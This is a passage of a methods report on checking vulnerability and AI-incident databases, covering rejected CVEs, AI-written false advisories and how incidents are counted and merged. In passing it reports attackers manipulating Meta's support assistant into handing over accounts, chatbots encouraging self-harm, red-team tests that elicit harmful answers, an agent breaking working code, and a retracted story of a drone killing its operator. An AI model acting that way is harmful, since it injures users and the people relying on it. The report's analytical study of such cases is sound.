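At least 65 of the other 88 entries still had a number that a script could misread as a current risk. INCIBE-CERT's 25 kept a CVSS score, Rapid7's 26 kept an EPSS score, and most of BaseFortify's 26 kept both.

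Open WebUI chose these databases because it had already found problems in them, so the 39 per cent is not an estimate for vulnerability databases in general. Open WebUI also promises to remove a database's page once the operator has corrected every record it complained about. Tenable and Askar Labs were among the ten databases listed in August but were missing by October. If they were removed because they had fixed their entries, the October figure is weighted further towards databases that had not.

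Some databases outside the audit correctly show that an entry has been withdrawn. Wiz's *CVE-2025-29446* gives the rejection notice and no score. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-51303 has been rejected* replaces the whole entry with the notice and its date. *CVE-2025-15603*, from Croatia's response centre, CERT.hr, also shows the notice but sets the score to 0.0. For anyone deciding what to patch, a zero is safer than the old score, but a researcher would have to remove the zeros before calculating average severity.

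The 144 entries are also far from independent, because a database that mishandles one withdrawal tends to mishandle many. The share of active entries ran from none at Rapid7 and BaseFortify to all of them at Positive Technologies. The effective sample size is therefore closer to six than to 144, and a confidence interval based on 144 would be much too narrow. The two blocked sites add more uncertainty. If both list all 26 records, the share of active entries across all eight databases could be anywhere from 29 to 55 per cent.

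Open WebUI is an interested party, since every stale entry makes its product look less safe. Its counts are easy to test because anyone can compare an entry with its status in the CVE list. Its statements that the flaws never existed need more caution. CERT.hr's copy of the notice for CVE-2025-15603 includes the project's explanation that a publicly known default key was reachable only if somebody started the server in an unsupported way. An administrator who did so would have had a real problem, even if VulDB was right to withdraw the record.

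The project has also had trouble keeping track of its own rejected records. In early August it listed nine, which it described as every withdrawn record about its software. The list left out CVE-2024-12868, which the project had not yet discovered.

### AI summaries of withdrawn flaws

Some vulnerability sites now use a language model to summarise each record. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* gives two examples in which the summary described a withdrawn flaw as real.

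BaseFortify's page for CVE-2024-7959 had a "Rejected" badge and the withdrawal notice, but it still gave a CVSS score of 7.7, an EPSS score in the 97.6th percentile and a diagram of the attack. According to its AI-written "Executive Summary", an attacker could use the flaw to reach internal services and possibly run commands. Open WebUI last confirmed the page's contents on 30 October.

The other example is Vulners' entry for CVE-2025-63391, which on 8 August showed no rejection notice alongside its summary. Text labelled "AI enhanced" described how remote attackers could obtain configuration data, cited other databases as corroboration and included advice to upgrade to a patched version. No patched version exists, because MITRE had concluded that there was no security issue.

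Open WebUI blames how the data is structured. On many sites the title, score, affected versions and weakness label of a rejected record still describe a flaw, and only a sentence in the description mentions the withdrawal. Open WebUI argues that a model summarising all these fields will always follow the majority of them, however good the model is.

Two examples cannot support such a strong claim. A capable model might well recognise that a record has been rejected when its description begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD". BaseFortify's summary may also date from before the withdrawal, which would mean that the model summarised the record correctly and the site failed to delete the summary. Open WebUI warns about summaries that remain after their records are withdrawn. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could give several models the same rejected records with and without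 the old scores and compare the summaries.

To handle both cases, a site's software should check the record's state before it calls the model. If the record has been rejected, the software should report only who withdrew it and when. It should also delete any earlier summary as soon as the state changes.

An error can do more harm when another program acts on the text. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix a fabricated flaw may look for a function that does not exist and then change working code. A summary that recommends upgrading to a nonexistent release could lead such an agent to search for it.

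### Tracing a claim to its first source

CVE-2025-63391 appeared to be well supported before MITRE withdrew it. Vulners' *CVE-2025-63391* (2025) lists ten related entries, including ones from the Chinese and European vulnerability databases, Red Hat and the security company Snyk. Nine are dated 18 December 2025, the day MITRE published the record, and Red Hat's is dated 00:41 the next day. So many organisations are very unlikely to have tested the flaw within a day, so most of the entries are probably automatic imports.

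The list looks even weaker when the entries are sorted by origin. Three of them are the CVE record, NVD's copy of it and the section that CISA added to it. A fourth is Vulners' own list of packages that depend on Open WebUI. For the remaining claim, NVD's *CVE-2025-63391* (2025) gives two references: a note on one person's GitHub account and the general list of issues for Open WebUI. The second does not point to any particular issue, so the note is the only source. Open WebUI's *CVE-2025-63391* (2026) likewise describes the record as derived from a public disclosure.

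Ten entries copied from one note amount to one piece of evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a flaw is as likely to be real as not, and that a note like this one is four times as likely to appear if the flaw is real. After reading it, the reader should put the odds that the flaw is real at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Four more independent notes would each multiply the odds by four, raising them to 1,024 to 1. But a site that imports every record will publish the claim whether it is true or false, so its copy leaves the odds unchanged. The note and four such copies still give odds of 4 to 1.

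The same organisation can publish both a copy of a claim and new evidence about it. Red Hat's import script only copied the claim when it opened a ticket for a fabricated SQLite record, but the company's later analysis of the code added evidence. A reader can trace a claim by following the references on each page back to someone who did new work, such as running the attack or reading the source code.

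The labels on links are a poor guide to whether sources are independent. OSV's API record for CVE-2026-51302 has four references and labels three of them "ADVISORY". These are the CVE record, NVD's page and the advisory in the claimant's GitHub repository, and the first two only repeat the third. The fourth reference links to the newest version of a SQLite source file. A reader who follows it will probably find the function that the advisory names, since SQLite added it in 2025, and could easily miss that version 3.41 does not have it. The OSV record also lists an alias that begins with "BIT", so at least one more database had assigned the false flaw its own identifier.

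When pages give no references, shared mistakes are the best clue to copying. Two people who examine a flaw independently may both get the version right, but they are unlikely to make the same odd error. Saving a dated copy of each page also helps, because a score can change overnight, as Red Hat's did.

### How the SQLite case changed in the retelling

News of the fabricated SQLite records spread within days, and many articles got details wrong. Readers can check these articles against Berger's 30 July post for JFrog, in which he counted 54 fabricated advisories out of 55, and the message Coopersmith sent the next day. Coopersmith wrote that the advisories covered three products (SQLite, the image library libraw and the audio library ESP32-audioI2S) and linked to the CVE list commit in which MITRE rejected the records.

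The most common mistake was to attribute the whole batch to SQLite. Hyrax's *Fake SQLite CVEs Rated 9.8 Critical Made It Into NVD* (2026) refers to "54 fabricated SQLite advisories", and Noqta's *AI Slop CVEs* (2026) refers to 54 of 55 SQLite records. AbcLinuxu's *55 kritických bezpečnostních chyb v SQLite je jenom AI slop* (Czech for "55 critical security flaws in SQLite are just AI slop") also describes every advisory as critical and false. Berger found one real bug among the 55, and three of the six tested records had high rather than critical scores.

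The mistake is easy to understand, because Berger's post has SQLite in its title and doesn't mention the other two products. It is less excusable in Hyrax, which includes the oss-security archive among its sources, because the subject line of Coopersmith's message there lists all three.

SC Media's *Bogus SQLite vulnerabilities highlight flaws in CVE pipeline*, a summary of an article in The Register, makes the opposite mistake by attributing all 49 of the advisories that Berger did not describe in detail to libraw and ESP32-audioI2S. This is wrong because one of the Fedora tickets, which Nair opened on 28 July, concerns CVE-2026-51298, a SQLite record that is not among Berger's six. Hipp also put the number of false SQLite records in the dozens.

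The 54 fabricated advisories came from a batch covering three products, many of them about SQLite, but neither Berger nor Coopersmith gives a number for each product. The figure of 54 is also not a count of false CVE records, since Coopersmith wrote that only some of the CVE numbers had published records. A researcher can get that count from the records in MITRE's commit.

Other retellings understated the size of the batch. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, an article for the French site Numerama, presents a single flaw with a score of 10 out of 10. ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that MITRE rejected "all six" records. Voss gives the same number in the essay *Six Bugs That Never Existed*, citing SQLite's own vulnerability page. Six is the correct number of records for Berger's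 tests, but the batch was larger.

Scores and dates changed too. Truesec's *False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System* gives the severity of CVE-2026-51302 as 10.0 without mentioning that this was Red Hat's first rating. Noqta dates JFrog's findings to 3 August, four days late, and says security teams faced "six phantom criticals" for roughly a week, although only three were critical and MITRE withdrew them after four days. Voss dates the episode to "this spring". Even Coopersmith, writing on the evening of 31 July, says JFrog published that day, one day after the date on the post.

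Baba Aissa says the record was withdrawn because SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, persisted. But Hipp says that pressure from other people worked and that MITRE ignores what SQLite's developers say.

Hyrax also altered a quotation. Coopersmith wrote that an honor system applies to MITRE and most other CNAs "which assign CVEs for code they don't produce themselves". Hyrax left out the quoted words without marking the omission, so a remark about CNAs that cover other people's software became one about nearly all CNAs. The original is a public email, so readers can quickly check the quotation against it.

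The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* is a more careful retelling. It names all three products, mentions the real bug and reports Red Hat's change from 10.0 to 7.6. But it says SQLite added the missing function "a year after" the version in the record. SQLite released that version, 3.41, in February 2023 and added the function in mid-2025, more than two years later.

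Most of these articles rely on Berger for the central claim that the flaws were false, so together they amount to little more than one refutation. Better support comes from people who looked at the code themselves, such as Khartskhaev in the replies to Nair and the analysts behind Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296*.

Copying can introduce errors that were never in the original record. Jericho collected examples from automated accounts on Twitter. UNDERCODE NEWS, which advertises AI-powered fact checking, announced a serious flaw in the web server Apache HTTP Server under a bogus CVE number. Trending Tech News gave another flaw the wrong number and tagged the post "#Cisco", although Cisco was not the vendor. Correcting the CVE list can't fix these errors, because they aren't in the list. A researcher who takes a number from one of these posts may find no record, or may attach the score and weakness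 type of an unrelated flaw. The product named in the post therefore has to match the product in the CVE record before the researcher copies anything else.

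## Deciding what counts as one AI incident

Researchers can usually tell whether two records describe the same vulnerability by reading the code. If both records point to the same faulty lines and one change repairs them, there is one flaw. AI incidents have no such test. Dozens of articles may cover the same death, a lawsuit may combine the claims of several families, and a database may file a company statement about thousands of cases as a single entry.

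The main databases use different criteria for where one incident ends and the next begins. As a result, two researchers can count the incidents in the same year's news and get very different totals, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

### Reports, incidents and variants

In AIID, later news about the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance goes into the existing record. Atherton and McGregor treat lawsuits the same way, so if the patient's family sues a year later, an editor should add that news to the record, and the incident count stays at one.

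Suppose the same company's robotaxi then blocks a fire engine in another city. The guide would call this a variant, meaning a distinct incident that involves the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. A shared topic isn't enough, so a rival company's robotaxi blocking an ambulance would be a new incident. Editors treat a variant as an alternative to a new incident, so a count of incident records may leave out repeated failures of one system.

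A lawsuit that covers several events needs to be split into separate incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) explains that each report in AIID is linked to at least one incident, so one filing by several families could support a separate record for each death. If the deaths have no records yet and an editor creates only one for the lawsuit, they are recorded as a single incident.

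The October 2026 version of the guide also lets editors keep a record for a whole campaign alongside records for single events within it, if both are useful and supported by evidence. For example, a voice-cloning scam that reached hundreds of people could have one record, and a victim who lost their life's savings could have another. Both records help someone looking up the scam, but a total that includes both counts that victim twice.

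AIID's editors can also merge two records of the same event by retiring one number and redirecting it to the other. Copies of the database that researchers downloaded before the merge will still contain both records, so a study should give the date of its copy.

### How AIM splits and bundles events

AIM has a four-day limit on adding articles to an event, so the family's lawsuit would probably become a second entry there, and the settlement perhaps a third. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note that articles about one incident often appear months or years apart, and conclude that the limit probably has a real effect on AIM's totals.

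AIM also includes composite records, which cover many events or a general trend in one entry. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) describe an AIM entry whose article reports that the security company Kaspersky blocked more than 697 million phishing attempts in one region over 12 months. Most of what they extracted from the article is general advice, such as checking a message's address before opening it. A researcher could count this entry as one incident or as none, and a program that adds up harms might count every phishing attempt.

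AIID has composite records too. According to Mengesha and colleagues, some of its entries contain hundreds of instances of a harm, and editors occasionally use one record for related events that the press covered as a single story.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots were becoming more or less dangerous for people who talk to them about suicide. They first defined the unit of counting by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them each year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts or failed to discourage them.

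A language model then searched AIID for records that matched the question. It estimated a range for the number of harms in each matching record, and the researchers added up the ranges. AIM cannot be downloaded in bulk, so they combined several filtered exports of up to 100 results each.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated harms in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
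| AIID records of individual cases | 2 | 6 |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

The 12 AIID records for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite records. Two of the composites account for almost the whole jump in estimated harms. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide, self-harm and other harms. The final digits of the estimates, 10,014 and 110,025, suggest that the other ten records contributed only about 14 to 25 harms in total.

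Neither composite matches the researchers' chosen unit. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts is a person at risk, and the chatbot may have responded well. A persona is a product that may have had thousands of harmful conversations or none. The language model therefore counted people, products and conversations as the same unit.

The third composite, an American Psychological Association warning about chatbots on Character.AI, had little effect on the total. The safety tests also had little effect, but they raise a separate question about what to count. In these tests, researchers deliberately prompt a chatbot to give harmful answers. The chatbot did produce those answers, so they arguably belong in a count of bad responses, but no distressed person received them. Their number also depends on how many tests somebody chose to run.

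AIM's count fell even more, from 77 matching entries for 2025 to three individual cases, after the researchers removed composites and duplicates. AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as AIID that year but half as many individual cases, so its larger volume gave no better coverage of this harm. The researchers recorded four harms in the three cases, probably because one was a murder-suicide.

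After cleaning, the number of individual cases tripled in both databases. This rise is more believable than the one in the raw figures, but a rise from one case to three could easily be chance, and the databases probably share some cases.

Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a lower bound, reasoning that the true harm cannot be smaller than what has been recorded. This works for individual cases but not for a range that a language model has guessed from a trend, because the guess may be too high. The mistake didn't matter here because their separate estimate was far larger, at about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They based it on usage data, the share of poor responses in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For a rarer harm, one composite record could push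 the lower bound above the true number.

It is safer to list composite records separately and leave their numbers out of the total. A composite can still be a useful lead, because its source article may name individual cases that have no record of their own. The researchers recommend that people check what the language model finds. Its matches fell within the range of human disagreement on two questions, but the researchers acknowledge that such a small test has almost no statistical weight.

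### Merging three databases into 9,001 incidents

Pooling the databases covers more events, but it also adds duplicates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined AIID, AIAAIC and AIM to compare AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. They counted one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, fines or recalls. Their procedure had five main steps:

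1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. Have a language model read the summary of each AIM entry that the other two databases do not cover. Keep the entry only if harm occurred and an AI system contributed to it.
3. Place records in the same candidate cluster if their dates are within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries use similar words.
4. Have the model divide each cluster into groups, one for each incident. At this step the model may not merge two records from AIID or AIAAIC, because human editors wrote those.
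5. Compare the remaining likely duplicates in pairs, including pairs from AIID and AIAAIC. If the model judges two records to be the same, repeat the comparison twice without showing it the first answer, and follow the majority.

This produced 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 (about two-thirds) appeared only in AIM.

The instructions for the fourth step tell the model to keep records apart when it is unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is sensible for a catalogue, since a later reader can spot two entries for one event and combine them, but after a wrong merge the second event has no entry to find. The surviving entry may also mix up two sets of victims or companies.

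For a count, however, the two mistakes are equal in size, since a missed merge makes the total one too high and a wrong merge makes it one too low. Because the rule makes missed merges more likely than wrong ones, the errors do not cancel out over thousands of records, and 9,001 is more likely to be too high than too low. The extra entries will also be spread unevenly, because an event that stays in the news for years has more chances to be entered twice than one that a local paper covered once.

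The 45-day limit probably adds to the problem. AIID dates an incident by the event itself where it can, whereas AIM uses the date of the news report. For the incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues found both the start of the harm and the database's date, the median gap was 117 days. If AIID dates a harm to January and AIM dates it to a news report in May, the limit will keep the two records out of the same cluster unless a shared article link has already joined them in the first step. The pairwise checks may catch some of the remaining pairs.

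The paper doesn't report how many records the procedure merged or screened out before reaching 9,001 incidents, so the exact reduction is unknown. A rough estimate for AIM can be made from the 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards it held when Mengesha and colleagues checked it earlier in 2026. If the procedure started from all 14,530 entries, it removed about 8,400 of them (58 per cent) or merged them into other records. If it started only from the entries AIM labels as incidents, it removed or merged about 3,100, or a third. Either way, AIM's total is a poor measure of the number of separate harmful events.

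The accuracy of the merging is also unknown. The paper reports close agreement between the model and a human coder on 100 incidents, but that test covered labels such as the type of risk and the company involved, not which records belong together. To test the merging, a researcher could sample a few hundred pairs of similar records, have two people judge whether each pair describes the same incident, and report separately how often the model merged wrongly and how often it missed a merge.

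Records that combine several cases are also hard to count. The model has to keep round-up and trend articles separate from single events, so a trend article that passes the screening for real harm can become its own incident. It then counts as one incident, whether it describes five cases or 50,000. Counting it once is much less harmful than adding 100,000 to the total, but the trend's entry still overlaps with the entries for the cases it mentions.

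Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller merge in more detail in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 602 candidate records about AI agents from 17 kinds of source, and a curator reviewed every suggested match. Merging removed 115 duplicates, or 19 per cent, and left 487 records. They also listed which candidates went into each record, so others can check each decision or count differently.

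They also state what counts as one record. A campaign gets one record however many victims or malicious files it involves. A vulnerability and its later exploitation get separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of whether real harm occurred. But not all their records are incidents in AIID's sense. Real harm had occurred in only 184 of the 487, and most of the rest describe vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated. Adding this registry to AIID without checking each record for real harm would mix incidents with vulnerabilities.

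### Counting 9,705 entries without merging

Popchanovska and colleagues used the same three databases to study how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They analysed 9,705 entries: 1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. They represented each entry by one article, the first that the database linked to it, so a heavily reported incident counted only once in each database unless the database had listed it more than once.

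They state that they did not remove duplicates across databases. The ten events in their case studies take up 17 entries. Six of the ten appear in more than one database, and one, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about refunds, appears in all three. The researchers picked these prominent cases by hand, so the overlap among ordinary incidents is probably smaller. But because duplicates remain, the number of incidents behind the 9,705 entries is unknown.

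The total is close to Allmendinger and colleagues' 9,001, but mostly by coincidence, so neither figure confirms the other. The two teams collected their data at different times, and only one of them screened AIM's entries and merged duplicates.

The missing merge affects the study's main results less, because the researchers report them separately for each database. They added nine types of response to an existing classification, and these made up 37 per cent of the labels in AIID, 37 per cent in AIAAIC and 42 per cent in AIM. An incident that appears in both AIID and AIM does not distort either percentage, but such overlap makes the three figures less independent than they look, since some of their agreement comes from the same events.

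Using one article per entry can also lead to wrong labels, because an article may cover more than one event. One AIID record concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having killed two of his sons. The article chosen for it also mentioned that Apple had suspended a news-summarising tool in the UK. The language model labelled the record as a case in which somebody had restricted an AI system, although Apple's suspension had nothing to do with ChatGPT or the Norwegian man. Reading a second article about the same incident would probably have exposed the mistake.

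### Linking new reports automatically

AIID's editors match each new report to an incident by hand. Russo and colleagues tested whether software could suggest the match. They used an October 2024 copy of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and set aside 475 reports for the final test. Their best method represented the meaning of each report's title and text as a list of numbers, did the same for every incident, and ranked the incidents by how similar their numbers were to the report's.

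| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Best method, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best method, titles and full text | 98.2% |

An editor choosing from three suggestions would therefore nearly always see the right one. Fully automatic linking is harder because the first suggestion has to be correct. The paper does not report how often it was, but its score for how high the correct incident ranked implies a rate of about 94 or 95 per cent. At that rate, automatic linking would attach roughly one report in 18 to the wrong incident.

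In a second test, the researchers trained the method on progressively more reports, added in date order. The share of reports with the correct incident in the top three started at 92.1 per cent, fell to 88.3 per cent in the third of five runs and ended at 95.3 per cent. More data helped overall, but the improvement was less steady than the paper suggests.

The larger limitation is that every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. Editors also have to recognise reports of new incidents, which the experiment did not test. Every incident has a first report, so with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, roughly one report in five would have described an event with no existing record. A method that always ranks the known incidents will offer three wrong suggestions for each of these. If an editor accepts one, the new event is added to an existing record instead of getting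 its own, which is the more serious mistake for a catalogue.

A better test would add reports in the order they arrived, hide all later incidents and allow the software to match a report to no existing incident. The researchers could then choose how similar a report must be to an existing incident before the software suggests a match. A stricter threshold would leave more duplicates but merge fewer distinct incidents.

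### One crash, several companies

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Mengesha and colleagues place such mandatory reports in their highest class of evidence. The reports still need merging, because a vehicle's manufacturer and operator may both have to report the same crash, and each may later send an updated version.

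Each row in NHTSA's public files is a report, and several rows may describe one crash. The files include a "Same Incident ID" field for linking those rows. To count crashes, a researcher should keep only the latest version of each report and count each linked group once. To compare companies, it is better to keep one row per company for each crash and not add the companies' totals.

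## Checking what an incident record says about cause, responsibility and harm

After a researcher has settled which records describe separate incidents, a record can still be wrong about what happened. The researcher therefore checks whether AI was involved, which system it was, who built it and who deployed it, what harm followed, and which of these answers are only allegations.

To answer them, open the reports attached to the record and copy the shortest passage that answers each question. Note who made the statement (an investigator, a court, the company, a victim's lawyer) and what that person had examined. If no passage answers a question, write "unknown". Allmendinger and colleagues set a similar rule for their coders, who had to support every label with a word-for-word quotation. Their quotations for a December 2018 accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey give these results:

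| Question | What the sources state | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI involved? | The official investigation blamed "an automated machine", which news articles called a robot | Automation is established, AI is an inference |
| Which system, and who built it? | The maker does not appear | Unknown |
| Who deployed it? | Amazon | Well supported |
| What harm followed? | The machine punctured a can of bear repellent, 24 workers went to hospital and 30 more needed treatment at the scene | Reported by the press |

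### Whether an AI system was involved

A product can contain AI that had nothing to do with the harm. In June 2026 the OECD's monitor, AIM, recorded that a drone's propeller had caught a Romanian naval officer's hand during an exercise off Texas. OECD's *Romanian Naval Officer Severely Injured by Shield AI V-BAT Drone* (2026) includes the accident because it counts the drone, which operates fully or partly autonomously, as an AI system. But a spinning propeller can injure a hand whether a person or a computer controls the aircraft. Unless the software started the propeller or moved the drone at the wrong moment, the injury would have happened without the AI, so the accident fails AIID's causation test.

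The harm is also uncertain. A second entry with the same date, OECD's *Shield AI's V-BAT Drone Causes Injuries Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), describes severed fingers among both US and Romanian navy personnel, whereas the first entry describes one officer with a partial amputation and fractures. Adding up the injuries in the two entries would count the Romanian officer twice.

In April 2026 a semi-autonomous combat drone crashed shortly after take-off in California. According to OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), the crash triggered an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". The investigation had only begun, so investigators could not yet have ruled out an engine or sensor fault, and the record should list the cause as "unknown".

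Other disputes are about definitions. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue that two entries in the AIAAIC repository are not AI incidents because no AI application caused the pollution. AIAAIC1724 concerns smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, and AIAAIC1695 concerns industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre. They also doubt that AIAAIC1561, a lawsuit over copyrighted material in the training of AI models, is an AI incident.

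The objection is right for a study of how AI systems fail, since no system failed in any of these cases, but it is weaker as a general criticism of the entries. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "development or use" of an AI system, and using turbines to power a model's training is arguably part of its development. AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents, and its scope includes environmental damage. Researchers therefore have to decide whether their study covers harms from building AI before they call such entries errors.

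Agarwal and Nene's *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) examined six AIAAIC entries from 2024 and found that three might not qualify as AI incidents. Two were about companies gathering training data, and the third was about scientific journals that had published AI-written introductions. Three out of six is weak evidence about the whole repository. Even if the six had been chosen at random, the 95 per cent interval would run from 19 to 81 per cent. They were instead the entries with "Global" as their country, a filter that probably favours disputes about training data over accidents in a particular place.

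### Who built the system and who deployed it

In April 2026 hackers began persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues list only Meta, following the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer as one that uses an AI system "under its authority".

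AIID's entry does not fit the database's own definition of a deployer either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the database's guide, which defines deployers as those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world". The hackers exploited Meta's assistant but were not responsible for it. The mistake may come from treating the case like a deepfake scam, in which the scammer chooses and runs the AI tool and so is the deployer. To identify the deployer, it helps to ask who was operating the system when the harm occurred. An attacker who only talks to somebody else's system is not operating it.

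The error affects any count of incidents by deployer. Richards and colleagues had to clean this field before using it, for example by changing "unknown-hacker" to "unknown".

AIID's definition of a developer includes anyone who produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system, so a company whose language model runs inside another firm's chatbot can appear in the developer field. Allmendinger and colleagues record such suppliers separately and leave them out of their main results. Including the suppliers would have raised the number of incidents matched to companies' financial filings from 1,901 to 1,954. A researcher comparing companies across databases needs to apply one definition of developer to every database, which requires checking the original articles.

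### Four ambiguities in AIID's records

Some records are hard to check because the event does not fit the form. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 AIID incidents and two schemes for labelling them. They describe four recurring problems:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear timing | In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the discriminatory part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to families ended | Keep one record for a long-running episode where separate events cannot be isolated |
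| Many similar events | A US regulator's investigation groups more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot | Link repeats as "variants", or build specialist databases |
| Harm spread across society | YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud videos most often to people who already doubted the result | Record the harm to society even if no individual victim is known |
| Missing facts | Logs of what an AI system received and produced are incomplete or destroyed | Mark each label as "known" or "potential" |

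The labels "known" and "potential" come from the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, which records the probable technical causes of an incident. Annotators also copy the relevant text from a report and explain their reasoning, so a later editor can upgrade or downgrade a label when new evidence appears. The scheme is the most useful of the remedies for anyone checking a record, but it covered only 188 incidents at the time, about a quarter of the database, and the main AIID record has no equivalent.

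The second scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered 214 incidents. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as an infringement of rights. Its developers reduced disagreement between annotators by refining the definitions and adding questions, but could not eliminate it. Annotators often cannot tell whether intangible harm occurred or was only possible.

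The remedy for unclear timing is the weakest, because a single record of a long episode still needs a date. As a partial solution, Allmendinger and colleagues have coders enter the earliest date the sources give for the harm and mark it "no later than" if the harm had already started by then. For the Dutch scandal, this would at least stop researchers from treating the date of a news story as the date families were first harmed.

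### Records whose story later changed

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S hit a tree in Spring, Texas, killing both men in it. Forbes' *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021), which the AI Incident Database attaches to its record of the crash, reported that police had found one body in the passenger seat and the other in the back. Another report in the database repeats a local station's account that investigators were "100 percent certain" nobody had been in the driver's seat.

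They were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in February 2023 that the driver had been at the wheel and had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash. According to Fortune (2023), the NTSB also determined that Autopilot could not have been used there because the street had no lane lines. Cruise control was not in use either, and investigators blamed the crash on speeding and intoxication, according to an update in Newser (2021).

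In March 2026, three years after that finding, AIID's title for Incident 337 was still "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People". ACC stands for adaptive cruise control. The title may date from early in the investigation, when NTSB (2021) reported that tests with a similar car showed cruise control could be engaged at the crash site. If no driver-assistance system was on, the crash fails the causation test, so under their own guide AIID's editors should reclassify or remove the record, not just retitle it. Newser, a news aggregator, did better by putting the NTSB's findings above its original story.

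Cautious wording in a title can reduce the need for later corrections. According to the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1552*, about a fatal crash into a Texas home in June 2026, the driver "reportedly said" a driver-assistance mode was engaged. That will remain true even if investigators find that the mode was off. But cautious words don't reliably show how certain a claim is now. According to the title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1297*, a blogger "allegedly" promoted a pornographic deepfake of the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, although the blogger had been found liable, according to the description. A script that treated "allegedly" as meaning "unproven" would misclassify this record.

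In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone killed its operator. Within days, Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation and that Hamilton "misspoke" about a thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* could not verify which simulations the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence for the original story.

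The story does not seem to have entered AIID, AIAAIC or AIM. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks the conduct of companies, listed it as The Guardian's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). The entry includes the retraction, but its headline adds a new error by mentioning generative AI, when the story was about a drone. Even the original version described only a simulated death, so a database should have filed it as a possible future harm at most.

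Official sources can be wrong about AI too. US prosecutors accused a cheerleader's mother of using doctored videos, and the case became famous as a deepfake crime. Gizmodo reports that several experts analysed one of the videos and found no evidence of digital alteration. Prosecutors admitted in May 2021 that they could not confirm the video was false, and dropped the cyberbullying charges on the day of the trial in March 2022. In both this case and the Texas crash, officials made the first claim before doing the technical examination that would settle it. A record should therefore give more weight to a source that has examined the car or the video than to an official who has not.

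### Whether some uncertainty is unavoidable

Paeth and colleagues argue that incident records will always contain some uncertainty, even if the law requires companies to report incidents. They distinguish facts that are unavailable to the editor from facts that nobody can obtain. A company may know which version of a model was running but not publish it, whereas nobody can consult a log that has been destroyed. They add that causation may be impossible to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system.

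The Texas crash is a good test of this claim. In April 2021 the cause looked unknowable because both occupants were dead and the driver's seat was empty, but an agency with the power and time to investigate answered the main questions. It found that the system was switched off, which ruled it out as a cause.

Much of the uncertainty in AIID's records is probably of this avoidable kind. Richards and colleagues found that since AIID began collecting official responses in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had one from a developer, deployer or similar party. They also point to a fatal self-driving car accident in which published official investigations helped a researcher identify 24 sources of risk. Most incidents have no such investigation.

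The claim still holds for a narrower group of cases. If a person harms themselves after talking to a chatbot, nobody can repeat that person's life without the conversation. Data on many users might show that the chatbot raises the risk, and full logs would show what it wrote, but neither would show whether this person would have harmed themselves anyway.

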